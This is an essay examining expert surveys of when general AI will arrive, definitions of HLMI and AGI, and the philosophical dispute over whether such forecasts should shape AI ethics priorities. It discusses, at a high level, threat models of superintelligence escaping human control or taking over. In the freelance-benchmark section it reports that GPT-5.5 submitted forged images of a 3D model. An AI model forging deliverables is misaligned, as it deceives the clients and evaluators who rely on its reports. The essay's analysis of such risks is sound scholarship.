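# Is General AI Near Enough to Shape AI Ethics Today? Expert Surveys and the Philosophical Dispute

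## General AI, expert forecasts and the question of priorities

General artificial intelligence (general AI or AGI) is a machine that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Since 2012 researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts when they expect such a machine, and some philosophers and computer scientists treat the answers as a reason to start working on its ethics now. Critics such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi reply that general AI is implausible and that worrying about it distracts from real and present problems.

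### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system handles one kind of task, or a few. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but neither machine could have done the other's task. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) writes that his robot vacuum cleaner gets better and better at cleaning the floor but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card. A narrow system may still outperform every human at its task, because "narrow" describes only the range of tasks it can do.

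Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) describes general, or human-level, AI as a machine, or a network of machines, that can carry out the same range of tasks as people. The familiar examples come from fiction, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which runs a spaceship, holds conversations and plays chess. Definitions differ a good deal. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Floridi uses "true AI" to mean a machine that really thinks and understands.

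A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes a superintelligent machine as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose such a risk, but even a terrible financial crisis would not, because people recover from it. Some people fear that superintelligence could escape human control and leave no chance of recovery.

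### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that links general AI to superintelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

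Good's article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and warning was not his main purpose. He thought someone would probably build one before the year 2000. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for perhaps double the cost.

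Chalmers restated the reasoning so that a critic can see which step to deny. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

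"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. Some critics reject the starting premise because they think the brain is more than a machine, or that engineers will never reproduce what it does. Others doubt that intelligence is a single quantity by which people, mice and computers can be ranked.

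The third premise requires that machines can improve on their own design and that the improvements do not shrink too fast. Suppose one generation of machines is 10 percent better than its predecessor, the next 5 percent better, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. The improvements never stop, but their total effect levels off at about 21 percent above the starting point. If each generation is instead 10 percent better than the last, only physical limits cap the growth.

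Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which concerns faster hardware. If human-level machines take two years to double their own processing speed, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If this continued, speed would in theory become infinite after four years. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

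### How to read a forecast

Surveys of experts often ask for more than one date. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which the probability that HLMI exists would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Suppose an expert answers 2030, 2050 and 2100. Because the probabilities are cumulative, she gives a 10 percent chance to arrival by 2030, 40 percent to arrival between 2030 and 2050, and 40 percent to arrival between 2050 and 2100, and leaves 10 percent for later or never. Reporting that she predicts general AI in 2050 would discard most of her answer, since she thinks it is as likely as not that general AI won't exist by then. The questionnaire also told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so their dates don't account for the chance of, say, a war that halts research.

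Researchers usually summarize such answers by putting all the 50 percent years in order and reporting the middle one, the median. If five experts give 2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and 2500, the median is 2040. The mean is 2141, about a century later, because of the one remote answer. The same thing happened in the Oxford survey, where the median 50 percent year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could not choose a year before 2012, but they could choose any year up to 5000.

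A median of 2040 means that about half of the experts who named a year gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. It doesn't show how much they disagree; the answers of the five imaginary experts above span nearly five centuries. It also summarizes opinions, which may be mistaken. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

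Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. This matters little for the 50 percent year, where 4.1 percent of answers were "never", but more for the 90 percent year, where 16.5 percent were. If they had counted "never" as later than any date, the median for the 90 percent year would have moved from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

The year by which forecasters see a 10 percent chance of human-level AI can matter as much as the median to someone deciding whether to prepare, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. *AI timelines* stresses that the dates are uncertain, so human-level AI may be a very long way off, or there may be little time to get ready.

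### What AI ethics covers, and why it must choose

AI ethics is the study of the harms that AI systems cause or might cause, and of the rules and designs that could prevent them. Its questions include whether predictive policing software treats some groups unfairly, what companies may do with personal data, and who is responsible when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. The field also covers the effect of automation on jobs, weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and Good's proviso, the problem of how people could keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

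Researchers, foundations and parliaments have limited time and money, so they have to choose which AI problems to work on first. People who argue about these priorities commonly sort the work into "near-term", such as correcting biased policing software, and "long-term", such as controlling superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels blend four different matters: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. An algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations, which would make it near-term by the first measure and long-term by the second.

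The more extreme effects of AI are often the less certain ones. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said nobody can work productively on that problem when no one is on the planet yet. The funder Open Philanthropy, by contrast, looked for developments that would affect more people more deeply, a standard that favours work on advanced AI even when much about it is speculative.

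### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about these priorities tend to conflate three questions: when general AI will come, whether it can plausibly come at all, and what either answer implies for work done now. The surveys bear directly on the first. The second depends on what intelligence is and whether engineers have any route to it. A date alone cannot settle the third, which also depends on how bad the outcome could be, how long the groundwork takes, and whether anyone can do useful work this early.

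One exchange shows how easily the debate shifts between when superhuman AI will arrive and whether to prioritize it now. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten human existence by using survey data to argue that experts do not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable the problem was to work on now.

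Some positions do not fit a simple split between believers and sceptics. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He still held that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion made it worth thinking about how to influence the result. Müller and Bostrom gave two separate reasons for research. The first is that the experts they surveyed think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad. The second is more modest. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would halt, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. This second argument does not depend on a date, so discrediting the survey would not refute it.

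### How the dispute took shape, 2012–2016

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to experts in 2012 and 2013, telling them that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book. That book, *Superintelligence*, appeared in July 2014. In it, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

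Public warnings had already begun. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, together with Russell, invoked Good's argument in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent. They also addressed present harms, discussing autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval, and only then whether people could control AI at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on such issues. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and called for international regulation, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

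Hawking went further in December, when he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reports the view of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter also expected full AI within a few decades, but he disagreed with Hawking about the consequences. He thought people would stay in charge for a good while and that the outcome would probably be good. In 2015 Bill Gates also expressed concern, in an online question-and-answer session. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his full reply, which said that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, and would become a concern "a few decades after that". These statements made the subject famous but added very little new evidence, which had to come from expert forecasts.

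Floridi replied to the celebrities by name. His *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, mocked both the "Singularitarians", who expect superintelligence, and the "AItheists", who think machine intelligence impossible. He considered true AI logically possible but utterly implausible. He called the worry "irresponsibly distracting" from evils such as famine, poverty and environmental disaster, and named the misuse of digital technology as the serious risk. In January 2016 he granted in the *Financial Times* that Hawking was right about what full AI could do, but added that the same holds for the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Later that year, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he illustrated the state of AI with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because it had absorbed the abuse Twitter users sent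 it.

Tay was fair evidence of what AI could do in 2016, but such evidence quickly goes out of date. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometric conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

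## What the surveys and the sceptics each mean by general AI

Whether the AI agents of late 2026 come close to general AI depends on what the term means. The survey researchers define it by the work a machine can do and have changed the definition from one survey to the next. Floridi defines "true AI" by whether the machine thinks and understands.

### Definitions based on work

In 2012 Müller and Bostrom needed a wording for their questionnaire that would not put off any group of experts. They expected resistance to "human-level intelligence", and they thought terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with particular camps. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as performing at least as well as a typical human in most professions. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.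 Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" was also unclear, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

The research group AI Impacts has used the same term in its surveys since 2016 but defines it differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 published AI researchers answered. On the 2016 definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much more demanding than the 2012 definition, because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. Respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge whether automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

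AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

A newer definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one better than about nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour, so it could meet this definition but be too expensive to count as HLMI in the 2016 sense. A machine that a laboratory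 kept to itself could count as HLMI but not as LEAP's AGI, which must be commercially available.

The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, named 2050 as the middle year. Together the two medians imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. In an occupation with a thousand members, about a hundred people perform above the 90th percentile, so the two standards differ greatly.

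| Term | Source | Whom the machine must match or beat | Range of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012 definition | Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | No limit |
| HLMI, 2016 definition | Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Below the human cost |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation | Below the human cost |
| AGI, 2026 definition | Forecasting Research Institute | A 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Up to five times the human cost |
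| True AI | Floridi | No one; it must think and understand | Not a matter of work | Not a matter of cost |

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined in 2016, by 2047, and a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) only by 2116.

This is strange, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, operates, writes notes and supervises trainees. If machines could do all of this better and more cheaply than people, they could do the surgeon's job. Achieving HLMI should therefore mean achieving FAOL, or very nearly. If anything, HLMI is the harder milestone, since "every task" may include things that nobody does for a living, yet respondents expected it 69 years sooner.

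Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the gap may be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. They also suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument above assumes. For the HLMI question, respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but for the FAOL question they were not. Before the FAOL question, they had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

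The order of the questions probably contributes to the gap. Someone who has just pictured the job that is hardest to automate will probably think of obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. The assumption about disruption would also widen the gap, but respondents would have to expect very long interruptions for it to explain seven decades. Nothing in the survey separates these explanations. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

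The phrasing of the question changed the forecasts substantially, even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. The researchers asked half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely it was to exist by certain years. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

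In an older poll, very different milestones produced dates only fifteen years apart. Müller and Bostrom describe a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI, who gave machines an even chance of passing an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Forecasters evidently do not work out a date from the exact words of a definition, so anyone who reports that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 should also mention that the survey behind that date produced the year 2116 as well.

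### A system that does desk work but no plumbing

Suppose a company sells a system that does all office work better than nearly any professional, at a modest price, but cannot fix a leaking pipe. It would meet LEAP's definition, which excludes physical work. It would not be HLMI in the 2016 sense, because plumbing is a task, and it would not bring about FAOL, because plumbing is also an occupation.

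The 2012 definition doesn't make clear whether a system that can do only desk jobs would qualify. In an economy with a hundred professions, sixty might be desk jobs, while 70 percent of workers have one of the other forty. Such a system could do most of the professions, but only 30 percent of workers have those jobs.

Some writers already define AGI by computer tasks alone. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses the term for an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. After trying Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, he called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks.

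The distinction between desk work and physical work may not last long. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap under Fable 5.2's control. The model also beat most purpose-built robot-control systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, though these tasks are much easier than finding a leak under a kitchen floor.

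### The agents of 2026 and the Remote Labor Index

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid computer work agents could take over, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project consisted of a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours.

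The agent received the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which a majority judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, scored 2.5 percent. Many failures were basic. About 36 percent of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and about 18 percent had problems such as corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

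The record then rose to 4.17 percent, and in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). By then the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, was using a stronger agent set-up, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client, checked the work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 for each project, while the other models had $50. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

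The set-up and budgets changed, so the scores don't isolate how much the models themselves improved. That matters less to a freelancer, who competes with the whole system. Mowshowitz thinks the latest gain alone is enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that AI previously couldn't.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent means it fell short of the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or physical labour, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had reached HLMI on either definition, or AGI as LEAP defines it. LEAP's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation and sets a higher bar than matching one freelancer. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two in the title, on tasks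 from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

The best agents still failed on more than 95 percent of the index's projects in February 2026, when a commentary in *Nature* argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already had general intelligence. The commentary was by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that the conclusion is "straightforward" once one clears away confusions and anthropocentric bias.

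The argument starts from clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however good it is at sums. Humans have breadth, meaning ability across many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports the authors' view that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every field, working like a human brain or surpassing humans. No person is perfect or masters every field, and people do not deny each other general intelligence for that reason.

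People judge one another's intelligence only by what they say and do, and the paper argues that machines should be judged the same way. It sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. In one such test in 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several domains. The superhuman tier, which few people reach, consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. The paper concludes that the best LLMs have met the first two tiers, and that this is more than anyone demands of a person.

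This is a low bar by the surveys' standards. No single person can do most human professions, let alone every task, so a machine with the general intelligence of one individual could fall far short of HLMI. Someone could consistently agree with the commentary and still not expect HLMI until 2047. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This invites confusion because many readers take "AGI" to mean something forecasters are still waiting for.

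Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought the commentary moved too fast even on its own terms. Daniel Story noted that it starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Yet when critics reply that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the commentary calls the demand anthropocentric and points to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner objected that Hawking was still an embodied human being. Conner also thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals. The commentary grants that LLMs do not do this as humans do, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when asked.

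### Performance and understanding

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He traces it to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent *is* intelligent. He argues that engineers now design LLMs to produce the language that people take as a sign of thought, so testing the models by that sign is circular. An LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, he writes, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference. Marcus similarly argues, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that success on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, does not entail general intelligence.

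The charge of circularity is strongest against tests of conversation, where judges can check little more than whether the answers sound right, and weaker when something outside the text decides the result. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or does not, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Freelance projects fall in between. 新智元 reports that GPT-5.5 once submitted forged images of a 3D model, and that an evaluator could detect the forgery only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

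Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, raised a much older objection. In principle, a look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that it matters how an answer is produced, just as a shopper who knows that someone has been making convincing fake fruit should no longer judge fruit by a quick glance. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but he considers this irrelevant because the example only has to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

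It does show that, but not that LLMs are like the table. Maudlin then treats LLMs as real examples of unintelligent systems with generally good output, which assumes what Chen and his co-authors deny.

If a machine did every job, from surgery to plumbing, better and more cheaply than people but understood nothing, it would satisfy both definitions of HLMI and bring about FAOL. It could also count as AGI for LEAP if it were on sale. It would not, however, be what Floridi calls true AI. A survey respondent who gives HLMI an even chance by 2047 and Floridi, who calls true AI utterly implausible, may therefore both be right. Floridi regards today's AI as "agency without intelligence", so he does not take better performance as evidence of understanding.

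The surveys and the sceptics can both be right only if machines can do every job without understanding anything, and that is open to doubt. Salvaggio gives the example of a chatbot that consoles a lonely person. A therapist might say that it fails at the job because it provides words without presence, while the user might feel consoled. If some jobs do require real understanding, FAOL requires true AI, so doubts about true AI also apply to FAOL. The AI Impacts questionnaire excludes advantages that come from being human, but its only example is jury service, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether the exclusion covers therapists.

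Older survey questions came closer to Floridi's concern. Müller and Bostrom reprint a question from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College about when machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent chose "never". That is ten times the share who answered "never" when Müller and Bostrom's own survey asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50 percent likely. The surveys had different respondents, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an expert can expect machines to do most people's jobs while doubting that they will reproduce every aspect of the mind.

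### Which sense matters for which ethical question

Performance is what matters for questions about jobs, because a translator can lose her income to a machine whether or not it understands language. FAOL and the 2016 definition of HLMI suit these questions well because they include cost. Forecasts using either definition don't predict when mass unemployment will occur, however, because respondents were judging what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

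Safety also depends on what machines can do, but only a few of their abilities may be dangerous. Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that excels at designing machines. A system that could do the work of AI researchers might set one off before machines could replace plumbers or surgeons, so the date for FAOL could be a poor guide to when the danger begins. Similarly, a government that automated the surveillance of its citizens would gain power over them even if its software understood nothing.

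Chen and his co-authors do not count autonomy as part of intelligence, but Danks told Johnson that systems that can affect the world without a human in between raise serious ethical and social problems.

Whether a machine understands matters indirectly for safety, because it affects how far people can trust the machine. Salvaggio worries that people who hear the label "AGI" will assume a machine knows things and weighs evidence as a person does, and will rely on it for judgements it cannot make. Developers can partly test whether a system is reliable by checking how often its answers are wrong, but such tests cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to include.

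A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, so that people can wrong it. Many philosophers link moral status to consciousness, and especially to the capacity to suffer. A mouse can suffer even though it cannot do any human job. If a machine did every human job but experienced nothing, there would be no suffering to consider. Understanding may not be enough for moral status either, since a machine might conceivably understand a proof and feel nothing. The survey definitions mention neither understanding nor consciousness, so if HLMI did arrive in 2047, people would still have to find out whether switching it off could harm it.

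## Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13

When Müller and Bostrom drew up their questionnaire in September 2012, they knew that predictions about AI had often been inaccurate, and they noted that such predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The median answer to their own question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, about 27 years after they asked it.

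### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people. The PT-AI group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organized in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most were theorists who did not build systems, and many distrusted claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group had attended two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Nearly all did technical work, and they agreed that AI research should return to its old goal of general intelligence.

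EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom compiled TOP100, a list of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, from Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. These authors were older and more senior than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

Müller and Bostrom emailed each person a unique link, then sent up to two reminders at ten-day intervals. For EETN, they could not get individual addresses and wrote to the association's mailing list. They received 170 answers, a response rate of 31 percent, but the rate ranged from 65 percent in the AGI group to 10 percent in EETN. They thought much of this variation depended on whether people knew of them. Members of PT-AI and AGI had been to conferences that one or both of them had organized or hosted, while most people in the other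 two groups had probably never heard of them. The AGI group also got the questionnaire about ten days after a conference on the subject, while the PT-AI group got it more than a year after its conference.

The 170 answers came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because some experts belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom emailed these experts once but counted their answers in each group. Computer scientists gave 107 of the answers, philosophers 20, and psychologists and cognitive scientists 14. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise in technical AI at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85.

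### The questions

Müller and Bostrom asked only four questions about AI and three about the respondent, because they expected more people to answer a short form. They listed "artificial intelligence" among the loaded terms to avoid, but still headed the web form "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence". Their invitation to TOP100 gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so these respondents had read the word "dangers" before judging whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. If the title made them more pessimistic, the effect can't have been large, because they were less worried than most of the others.

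Before asking for any dates, Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a list of research approaches and asked which might contribute the most to HLMI. They called this "priming" and hoped that thinking about how HLMI might be built would improve the predictions. Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came top with 47.9 percent, while 39.6 percent ticked artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, and 32.5 percent ticked methods that were still completely unknown. Respondents' choices showed no relevant correlation with the dates they gave later. It is impossible to tell whether the priming helped, because every respondent saw the list and there was no unprimed group.

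Respondents then gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to exist. For the remaining two questions, they assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. They estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI and within thirty. They also divided 100 percent among five descriptions of HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

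### When respondents expected HLMI

The table gives the median year for each probability, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
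| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

Some of these numbers circulate with errors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists a response rate of 43 percent for PT-AI, which is probably the number of respondents copied into the wrong place. It also lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the TOP100 medians, but those are the medians for all four groups combined. This mistake puts the most cited researchers' median for the 50 percent year ten years too early.

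The means are later than the medians because of a few very remote answers, and in a small group a single answer can change the mean greatly. If one of the 26 EETN respondents had changed a 90 percent year from 2100 to 5000, the group's mean would have risen by about 112 years without changing the median. The medians are therefore a better guide to the typical respondent's view, though they don't show that a few people expected HLMI only in the very distant future.

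They also don't show the "never" answers. Two people chose "never" for the 10 percent year, seven for the 50 percent year and 28 for the 90 percent year, so almost nobody in the sample was sure that HLMI was impossible.

On the opening question, however, 17.8 percent of respondents, or about 30, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Unless many of them skipped the questions about dates, more than twenty of them rejected every method and then named a year by which they thought HLMI was as likely as not. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough, but the apparent contradiction is a reason not to read too much into any one ticked answer.

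### Superintelligence and its effects

The median respondent put the chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI at 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. The next table gives medians for superintelligence and means for the effect on humanity.

| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
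|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The last two columns add up to the survey's best-known result, a 31 percent probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Respondents gave good outcomes 52 percent. The AGI group gave catastrophe the highest probability, 24 percent compared with 8 percent in TOP100, but it also thought an extremely good outcome was more likely than TOP100 did. Its members put 52 percent of their probability on the two extremes, compared with 28 percent in TOP100.

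The 18 percent for "extremely bad" is the average probability that respondents gave to that outcome, so it doesn't show how many of them expected a catastrophe. If nine experts out of ten put the risk at 10 percent and the last put it at 90 percent, the average is 18 percent, but only one of them thinks catastrophe likely. People often misreport the figure as a share of the experts. *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, a post by DaveS7 on the technology site Slashdot, quotes a newspaper's claim that "a full 18 percent" of them believed superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe.

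In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance to the two bad outcomes combined. So the concern among the most cited researchers did not come from one or two alarmed individuals, although the group put most of its probability on good outcomes.

Respondents judged the long-run effect of HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom presented the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". The difference matters little to someone who expects superintelligence soon after HLMI, but half of the TOP100 respondents gave it a chance of 50 percent or less within thirty years of HLMI. Some of the "bad" outcomes they had in mind may have been mass unemployment or automated warfare without superintelligence.

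### The weight of the AGI group

The AGI group made up 20 percent of the people invited but supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42 percent. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, both in this group and in the whole sample. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The median of a combined sample always lies between the lowest and highest of its groups' medians, so without the AGI group the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050.

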